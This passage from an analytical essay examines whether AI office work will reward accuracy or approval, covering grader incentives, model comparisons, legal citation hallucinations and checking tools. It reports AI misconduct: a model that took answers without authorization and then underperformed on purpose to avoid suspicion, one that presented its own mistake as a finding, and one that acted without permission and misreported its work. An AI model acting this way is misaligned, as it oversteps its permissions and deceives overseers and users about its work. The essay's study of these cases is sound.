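Models newer than o3, which dates from 2025, show related behaviour, although safety training could have reduced the problem since then. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the answers to a task without authorization, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

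In the last column, the late version broke its promise only 9% of the time once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This is encouraging, because a developer whose graders reliably detect dishonesty may get an honest model, at least when the model expects to be graded. Office work is a hard case because so much of it goes unread. One could ask a model to write the same report many times, say in half of the instructions that a librarian will look up every reference, and compare the number of invented references in each half. But a model might recognize this as a test, which is why Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead of instructions.

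Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because following the grader's preferences scores well on many kinds of task. On that reasoning, varied training should encourage it more than narrow training does. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts. If all of them are on tax forms, a trick that works only on tax forms could be rewarded 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, that trick can be rewarded only ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

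This is a prediction, and the same reasoning could favour accuracy, because getting the answer right also works on every kind of task if graders can recognize a right answer. Variety should therefore favour persuasion over accuracy only to the extent that graders are easier to win over with a persuasive answer than with a correct one. Training on more kinds of office work might make this problem worse, since graders have no answer key for much of it.

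### Would a buyer notice which model does better work?

Buyers could still push developers towards accuracy by choosing the models that do better work. In November 2026 Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described how the research group Epoch AI had tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and none of the six models met it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

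An index can hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores for the models' predecessors: 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Someone buying a model to draft policy documents learns little from any of these numbers.

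A buyer might not notice the 17-point gap at work without looking closely. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up would have seen an interesting result, and would have needed to ask how the experiment worked to learn that it was a mistake.

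Suppose a buyer orders one report from each of two models and checks ten requirements in each report as strictly as Epoch would. If one model meets each requirement 82% of the time and the other 65%, and the requirements are independent, a rough calculation puts the better model ahead in 73% of such comparisons, behind in 13%, and level in the rest. To be reasonably sure of detecting the gap, the buyer would need to check about 100 requirements for each model, or ten reports from each. If the buyer can judge only the requirements that show on the page, such as layout and clarity, the two models may look equally good however many reports the buyer reads.

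The result can also go out of date quickly. In October the earlier versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%, so a company that finished a careful comparison then would have found no reason to prefer either.

A buyer who looked for a second opinion in November would have found the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Both results can be correct, because the tasks were different and some GDPx scores are lower because a model's safety filters blocked the task. But together they make it hard to call either model more accurate overall. Buyers also can't rely on published benchmarks in general. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had just reviewed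 eight of them. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

Kan and colleagues also suggest that online opinion about models mostly reflects how pleasant they are to work with. If so, buyers who follow that opinion are choosing models for their manner. Yet the same article describes OpenAI's latest models as "extremely unpleasant to work with" and attributes this to very heavy reinforcement learning. If that is right, the developer with the top score neglected its users' approval in pursuit of results, the opposite of what we would expect if approval drove everything. Both remarks are the opinions of experienced testers, who surveyed nobody.

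There is even less evidence on how ordinary companies choose AI models. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* describes one firm's own trial. GPT-6 Astra produced writing, consulting work and designs that the reviewers wanted to keep, but it tended to add text and interface elements that nobody had asked for. Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps, so they stayed with it, writing that "a beautiful first result isn't always a finished product." This firm looked past the first impression, but it also publishes reviews of AI models, which gives it more practice and more reason to do so than most companies have.

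A company may choose a model for its price rather than its quality. Kan and colleagues point out that the cost of Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks. A company that picks a cheaper model for routine letters, knowing that it makes more mistakes, is accepting inaccuracy to save money, and may be right to. It would show a preference for polish over accuracy if it chose between two models at the same price and took the one with more polished output, knowing that the other made fewer errors.

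A company can test models fairly cheaply on finished projects, whose outcomes it already knows. It could give each model the documents that staff had at the time and compare the model's recommendations with what turned out to be true. The company would have to choose projects whose results never appeared online, because a model might otherwise have seen them in training.

### The model that OpenAI held back

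The best evidence that a developer will turn down a more impressive model comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

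*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more likely than its predecessor to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. She said it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done.

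An office that judged by appearances would probably reward AI that writes well and falsely reports that it has completed work. The model became more capable and less honest at the same time, which fits the pessimistic view, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether graders' approval caused this. The decision to cancel it fits the optimistic view, because OpenAI gave up a product that many customers would probably have liked, at least at first.

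It was also not a one-off. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model released earlier that month, describes an evaluation of alignment (how well a model does what people want it to) that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. The launch announcement advertised GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most aligned model and mentioned its transparent communication, so the company evidently thinks honesty helps sell a model.

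Still, OpenAI found the problem in testing before any customer could, so the case is evidence of the developer's standards but offers little evidence of what buyers would accept. We also don't know whether dishonesty alone would have stopped the release. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, and a model that uses outside tools without permission could cause a much more public disaster than one that overstates its work.

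Honesty about one's own actions is also narrower than accuracy. A model could pass OpenAI's test by truthfully reporting that it wrote 40 references from memory and checked none of them. Those references could still be fake, though a user who read the admission would know what to check.

False reports of completed work are unusually easy to measure because an AI agent's actions leave a log. When a model claims that it ran the tests or opened the source, the developer can check the log to see whether it did. If every developer published how often its model claimed checks it had not made, for example as a number of tasks per thousand, buyers could compare models on honesty without having to catch the errors themselves.

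### Code and the limits of tests that run

When developers train a model to write code or solve mathematics, they can reward it for being right, because they can run the program against tests or compare the answer with a known one. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares open models before and after this kind of training. It reports that the models usually gain "finishing" and "reliability", meaning that they more often complete their reasoning within the limit and get the answer right. They rarely gain "reach", the ability to solve problems that were previously beyond them.

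Reliability may be the more valuable gain for an office, but the training material covers a narrow range. Although physics problems often have definite answers, physics made up at most about 1% of the data in all but one of the training recipes with a disclosed data mix. These comparisons can't show whether a model that has learned to be careful in mathematics is also careful about footnotes in a staffing review.

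Output control works only as well as the tests behind it. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training rewarded the model only for passing tests, but the model still became better at misleading people because the two easy tests used were a poor substitute for the full set. A developer that rewards a program for passing a few checks may get one that passes only those checks.

Newer evaluations of coding models try to address this with harder, more realistic work. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes and getting bills right. The solutions aren't online, so a model can't have memorized them. The best performer, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. A high score wouldn't prove that a developer had trained its model to the same standard, but developers have plenty of room to climb this ranking by building models whose code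 works.

In many software projects, a maintainer responsible for the code decides whether to merge a proposed change. Maintainers can be wrong, but they know the code and will probably have to repair it if a change breaks it. In the checking formula, they bear a large share of the losses. Their approval is therefore much better evidence of correct work than a vote from an anonymous website visitor. An evaluation of consulting reports could similarly ask the people who would have to carry out a recommendation whether they would stake their own budget on it.

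### Which work tells developers about truth

What a developer learns from a piece of work depends mainly on what happens when the work is wrong.

| Kind of work | What usually happens if it is wrong | What the developer learns about |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers, code with thorough tests | The check fails at once | Truth |
| Code with only a few simple tests | It may pass | Partly truth, partly what the tester thought of |
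| A change that a maintainer reviews | The maintainer rejects it or has to repair it later | Mostly truth |
| A model's account of its own actions | The log contradicts it | Truth, if the developer compares the two |
| Reports with references | Nothing, until somebody looks them up | Mostly approval |
| Strategy advice, policies and forecasts | Little, often for years | Approval |

Epoch's results are consistent with this division. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgement. But clearly defined tasks may simply be easier, for people as well as models.

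Of the entries in the table, references are the one developers could change most easily. A program can check whether a cited article exists, so developers could penalize invented references during training without using a grader, but no comparable program can check whether a city has 330 more staff than it needs. If developers fix references first, invented ones should become rare while bad recommendations remain about as common as before. Readers who learned from the Deloitte cases to treat a false footnote as a warning would then lose that warning without getting better advice.

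## What makes organizations pay for accuracy?

Documents that lawyers file in court should be the most likely to get checked, because the other side gains by finding a false reference and the judge can punish whoever signed the filing. A consulting report or compliance file rarely has a reader who gains by finding errors. If the threat of punishment doesn't make lawyers careful, it probably won't make consultants much more careful.

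### Penalties in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually citations. It covers cases where the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By late November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

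The total can only rise, so the quarterly figures are more useful. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. This is the first sign of a decline after several years of rapid growth. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 4 cases involving a lawyer in the United States in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025.

The growth in cases up to 2025 doesn't prove that penalties failed. Lawyers were using AI far more by then, and Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he had to go back and find the earlier ones. Still, a federal judge in New York had fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, and the story was famous. The fine may have deterred some lawyers, but it didn't stop hundreds of others.

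The recent fall may also be smaller than it looks. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter. If those counts were taken at the same time, Charlotin was still finding at least 33 older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters will keep rising. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern, and judges who have seen many invented citations may stop writing about them at length. On the other hand, AI use was still increasing, so even a level number of cases would mean fewer per user. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

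Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before. His list can show whether they are, because it records invented cases separately from real cases that a filing misrepresents. A better model or a lookup tool removes most invented cases, but someone usually has to read a real case to notice that a filing misrepresents it. If misrepresentations fall as fast as invented cases, lawyers have probably become more careful.

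Britain has no comparable evidence of a decline. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes that he had expected the technology to solve the problem by now and "was proved wrong". His 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases. He classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. People representing themselves are also the largest group in the American data, and they aren't subject to professional discipline.

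### How much the penalties deter

Penalties vary widely, as shown by Vaquill's examples and two further cases reported by Embry (2026), in *A Pox On Everyone's House*, and in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

| Case | What happened to the lawyers |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 fine |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension of a year and a day, of which 90 days served |
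| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204 in penalties and fees |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court, 2026 | $2,500 fine |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| A Mississippi case, 2026 | All four attorneys disqualified |
| A Massachusetts insurance dispute | Barred from the case, with up to $10,000 in costs |

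Most lawyers receive lighter penalties. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Some entries record only a warning.

A $3,000 fine is too small to justify much checking. Suppose a brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and checking it by hand takes two hours that the lawyer could have billed at $200 each. Even if every invented case led to a fine, checking would save an average of only $150 in fines and cost $400 in lost billing. But suppose one in five lawyers who are caught also loses $100,000 of work through suspension or departing clients. The average loss from being caught rises to $23,000, and checking is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above about 35%. So discipline and reputation probably deter lawyers more than fines do.

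Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers who file invented citations still win "because they were right on the merits". That seems fair to the client, but it also gives a client who cares only about winning less reason to demand accuracy.

Courts have also said they would have been more lenient with lawyers who owned up. In *Fletcher*, the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. This encourages people to correct their mistakes, though it slightly weakens the incentive to check beforehand, since apologizing takes less work than reading the cases.

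Insurance could give even firms that never get caught a reason to care about accuracy, because they pay premiums too. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities related to AI from some policies. An exclusion makes a firm bear more of its own losses, which should make it more careful, but an insurer that doesn't cover an error has no reason to ask how the firm checks its work. Armilla, a startup that launched cover with Lloyd's insurers in 2025, instead assesses an AI model before insuring it. The policy pays if the model later performs worse than expected, so the insurers' losses depend on how accurate the model is. This suits a customer-service chatbot better than a staffing review, because someone can count a chatbot's wrong answers.

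### Writing accuracy into a contract

A client can set its own penalties when it hires a consultant instead of waiting for a court. Many of the terms governments have proposed concern disclosure. The British Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Procurement* (2024) suggested questions for bidders about their use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that let an agency require a supplier to disclose its use of AI and get approval for it.

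Disclosure alone protects buyers poorly, as Western Australia found with Deloitte's analysis of the university mergers. A duty to verify would protect them better, if they can test whether the supplier has met it. The contract could require a link and the supporting passage for every reference, and let the buyer withhold part of the fee if a sample contains an invented source.

Checking a small sample of a report's references is often enough to expose invented ones. If five of 100 references are invented, checking 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one. If the supplier forfeited a fifth of a A$440,000 fee whenever this check found an invented reference, it would expect to lose about A$60,000 on such a report. If it instead had to refund the whole fee, but only when outsiders discovered the fault, and they discovered one faulty report in twenty, its expected loss would be only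 A$22,000. A modest penalty with a likely check therefore deters more than a large penalty that depends on chance discovery.

The official who runs the check may not want to find problems, especially if a minister needs the report by Friday. A procurement officer may feel the same way about a supplier's security report. Giving the sample to an audit office would help, because its staff didn't hire the consultants and don't have to meet the deadline.

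### What a citation checker can see

Checking a sample of references, or even all of them, is getting cheaper, so it is worthwhile even for people with little at stake. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes the usual steps. A program tests whether the reference's link or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) works, whether the title and authors match the record there, and whether the reference matches entries in indexes such as PubMed and Google Scholar. A person then checks any reference that fails, because the indexes have gaps and a real reference may be oddly formatted.

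The available citation-checking tools raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on three documents with 104 references, of which 33 had problems ranging from a wrong author to a source nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
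| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If two of a report's 100 references were invented, RefChecker's rates imply that it would flag both, along with about 50 sound ones. Checking only the flagged references would still halve the work of looking everything up. But a busy analyst who finds that the first ten warnings are false may well ignore the rest.

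These results come from a small test, and many of the errors arose when the tools misread a PDF. Tools make fewer errors with better data. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 citations that its automated process had flagged as invented and found that eight were real. The two results aren't directly comparable, because all of that study's references came from AI systems and more of them were likely to be fake.

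In law, the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database, but its coverage is incomplete. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI citation checkers on legal briefs, 132 of the correct citations were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Someone with a subscription to a commercial database could quickly confirm that most of the flagged citations are correct.

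It is also easier to check that a case exists than to check that it has been cited correctly. Hicks, who works for Free Law Project, notes that its lookup doesn't test whether a case supports the point it is cited for. The case may also have been overturned, or come from a court whose decisions don't bind the court hearing the dispute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a dissent, an agency's web page and a controlling statute can't all support the same kind of claim, so a legal statement isn't reliable just because its citation is real.

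AI systems can do part of this harder check. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test, GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented cases but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, and most of its warnings were false. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.8, was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of all the errors. A firm therefore has to choose between a checker that misses errors and one that wastes staff time on false warnings.

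Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, made the task easier by giving eight models the passage that each citation relied on. Of the 1,453 citations, 949 misrepresented the passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores that account for both missed cases and false alarms ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 when the passage contained nothing to support the claim, but only from 0.17 to 0.53 when the citation made a finding sound broader or narrower than it was. Some of those low scores come from models that detected an error but labeled it as the wrong type. The paper also reports average scores above 0.9 for separating correct from incorrect citations, but the highest of these can't be reconciled with its lower scores for recognizing correct citations (0.78 to 0.86).

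People misdescribed sources long before language models existed. A review of 15 earlier studies found that the rate of quotation errors in scientific papers was 14.5%, most of them serious (cited in *sciwrite-lint*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 0.2% and 1.9% of references were invented in 2025, depending on the collection of papers (cited in Badalova and Mayr). A tool that removed every invented reference would therefore leave the more common problem of misdescribed sources.

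### How often current models invent sources

Models may stop inventing references even if no one checks them. How often a model invents references depends heavily on what it is citing and whether it can look anything up.

| What the models cited | Models | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| Thai statutes, from memory | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Thai statutes, from memory | Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
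| Thai statutes, from memory | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| American court cases | GPT-5.1 (2025) | 6.6% |
| Biomedical papers, without web search | Five models released in 2026 | 35.3% of responses |
| Papers from a list supplied to the model | Models from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro | At most 1.2% |

The Thai figures come from *NitiBench+* (2026), the biomedical ones from *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), and the last row from *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). The American figure comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who found a lower rate, 1.2%, for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models haven't always been better.

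The gap between statutes and biomedical papers is partly due to timing, because the Thai test included models from November 2026. But a country also has a limited number of laws, which lawyers quote repeatedly, while most of the millions of medical papers are rarely mentioned. Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training text therefore predicts more invention for the papers.

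Some of the improvement comes from models declining to answer, which is better than inventing references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented biomedical references, but it answered only about half of the prompts, so the rate among the references it supplied was roughly double that.

The last row of the table matters most to organizations because it describes how a sensible firm would work. A model that chooses from real records almost never invents a source. A consultancy that still publishes invented sources in late 2026 is probably using an old model or letting a newer one cite from memory. Both are easy to change, so haste is becoming a weaker excuse.

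Lower error rates per citation don't necessarily mean fewer errors per document, though. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that newer models cite more cases and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. Access to real documents also doesn't prevent a model from misreading them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that search real cases still gave invented or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools are now a couple of years old, but Hicks describes more recent research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have kept, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

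Published science doesn't yet show the improvement. An audit in *The Lancet*, summarized by Badalova and Mayr, found invented references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Papers take months to appear, so many of the invented references in early 2026 probably came from 2025 models. If better models can solve the problem, the rate should fall during 2027 even if authors and editors change nothing.

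### When errors cost money at once

Some organizations learn that an output was wrong from their own losses, without a court or a checking tool. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one of them. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved, but few managers who had been through that loss would have let anyone install untested software again.

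Even so, the prospect of losing the company hadn't made Knight check for errors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order found that nobody had reviewed the technician's work. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read such messages. A firm can stand to lose a fortune from an error and still not look for one if nothing has gone wrong lately.

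Trading also gives slower and less reliable feedback than it seems to. Engineers notice a failed server within the hour, but a bad forecast can make money by luck. Suppose an AI-written strategy beats the market by an average of 4% a year, with a typical swing of 8% either way. It would take about 16 years of results for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. In the meantime, a fund could keep a worthless strategy or drop a good one.

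Engineers deal with a similar delay by having someone repeat the calculation before construction starts. A mistake might not show in the building for decades, but a second engineer can find it in a week. A client could have a consultant's main figures checked the same way, and pay for it by commissioning fewer reports.

### How checks turn into ceremonies

Institutional theorists would reply to nearly all of this that organizations can satisfy a demand for checking without checking anything. Several courts now want lawyers to promise more explicitly that their citations are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed a similar change. But American lawyers already vouch for what they sign in federal court, and those who filed invented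 cases had signed those filings. Another signature will help only if it reminds people to check. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered requiring such certificates and decided against it.

People may also believe the software has already done the checking. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought her AI platform was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself. She was wrong, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. She trusted the program in the way people trust their colleagues under Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence.

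Corrections can be ceremonial too. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette*, a similar correction deleted the fake cases but left the claims they had supported, and the judge called it a cover-up. Masnick describes a third case, in which the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

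In *Leiske*, the ceremony failed because the defendants also read the second version. Most clients don't read the corrected version when a consultancy assures them that the corrections don't affect its findings.

### When organizations start to mean it

Rules that an organization adopts for show can later be enforced. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett studied an American elementary school that had accepted the language of accountability while teachers went on running their classrooms as they liked. Then a new principal arrived with a mandate to enforce the rules, and she monitored the teachers' work. Hallett calls this "recoupling", because it brought daily practice back together with the formal rules. The change left teachers unsure what their job was and how to do it well, and they organized against the principal.

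*From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes how hiring can quietly lead an organization to follow a method it had only claimed to use. A government agency in a post-communist country had adopted a formal budgeting method under outside pressure, but its managers disliked it and kept using their own judgement. They still needed people who understood the method well enough to produce convincing paperwork, and the people they hired tended to believe in it. As these newcomers gained numbers and influence, the agency began to allocate money as its paperwork described.

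The same could happen at a bank that appoints someone to verify AI output mainly to please a regulator. The appointee has probably trained for the job and may resent signing off on work that nobody has checked. Her success will depend on how many people like her the bank hires and whether it promotes any of them. A chief executive who suddenly orders staff to verify everything will probably get a reaction more like the one at Hallett's school, especially if she doesn't extend their deadlines.

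Each study follows a single organization, so they show that recoupling can happen but not how often. Recoupling also doesn't rule out means–ends decoupling, because the school's accountability rules weren't necessarily better for pupils than what the teachers had been doing before.

### Asking authors to explain themselves

The theoretical computer science conference STOC has tried to redesign its submission process instead of adding a signature. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Experimental rules for the 2027 conference limit each person to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

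The cap makes each submission a little more valuable, since a careless paper uses up a place that a better one could have had. Publishing the names means that a bad paper can embarrass its authors even if the conference rejects it, whereas a quiet rejection used to do them almost no harm. In terms of the checking formula, authors now bear more of the loss from an error, and outsiders are more likely to find it.

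Submissions have roughly doubled despite the rules. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026, though there might have been more without the cap. Reviewers have twice as many papers to judge, so each may get less scrutiny than before. A video doesn't show whether a proof is correct, because an author can understand an argument and still have overlooked the step where it fails.

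Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect partial repairs like these rules, which restore one function of a document but not the others. Their example is a recent proposal to award mathematics doctorates for demonstrated expertise, even when AI produced the results. Students would still learn and have to defend what they knew, but the thesis would no longer be their own achievement. The STOC video similarly gives evidence of understanding, and preparing it may make an author think harder. But it can't restore the anonymous review that the conference gave up when it published authors' names. Anonymity protected unknown authors from reviewers who prefer famous ones.

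A government that made consultants explain their reports in person would face the same limits. Officials could ask where a figure came from and see whether the consultants knew, which might have exposed the double counting in Wellington. But they probably wouldn't learn about an invented footnote, because people don't read footnotes aloud in meetings, so they would still need a citation checker.
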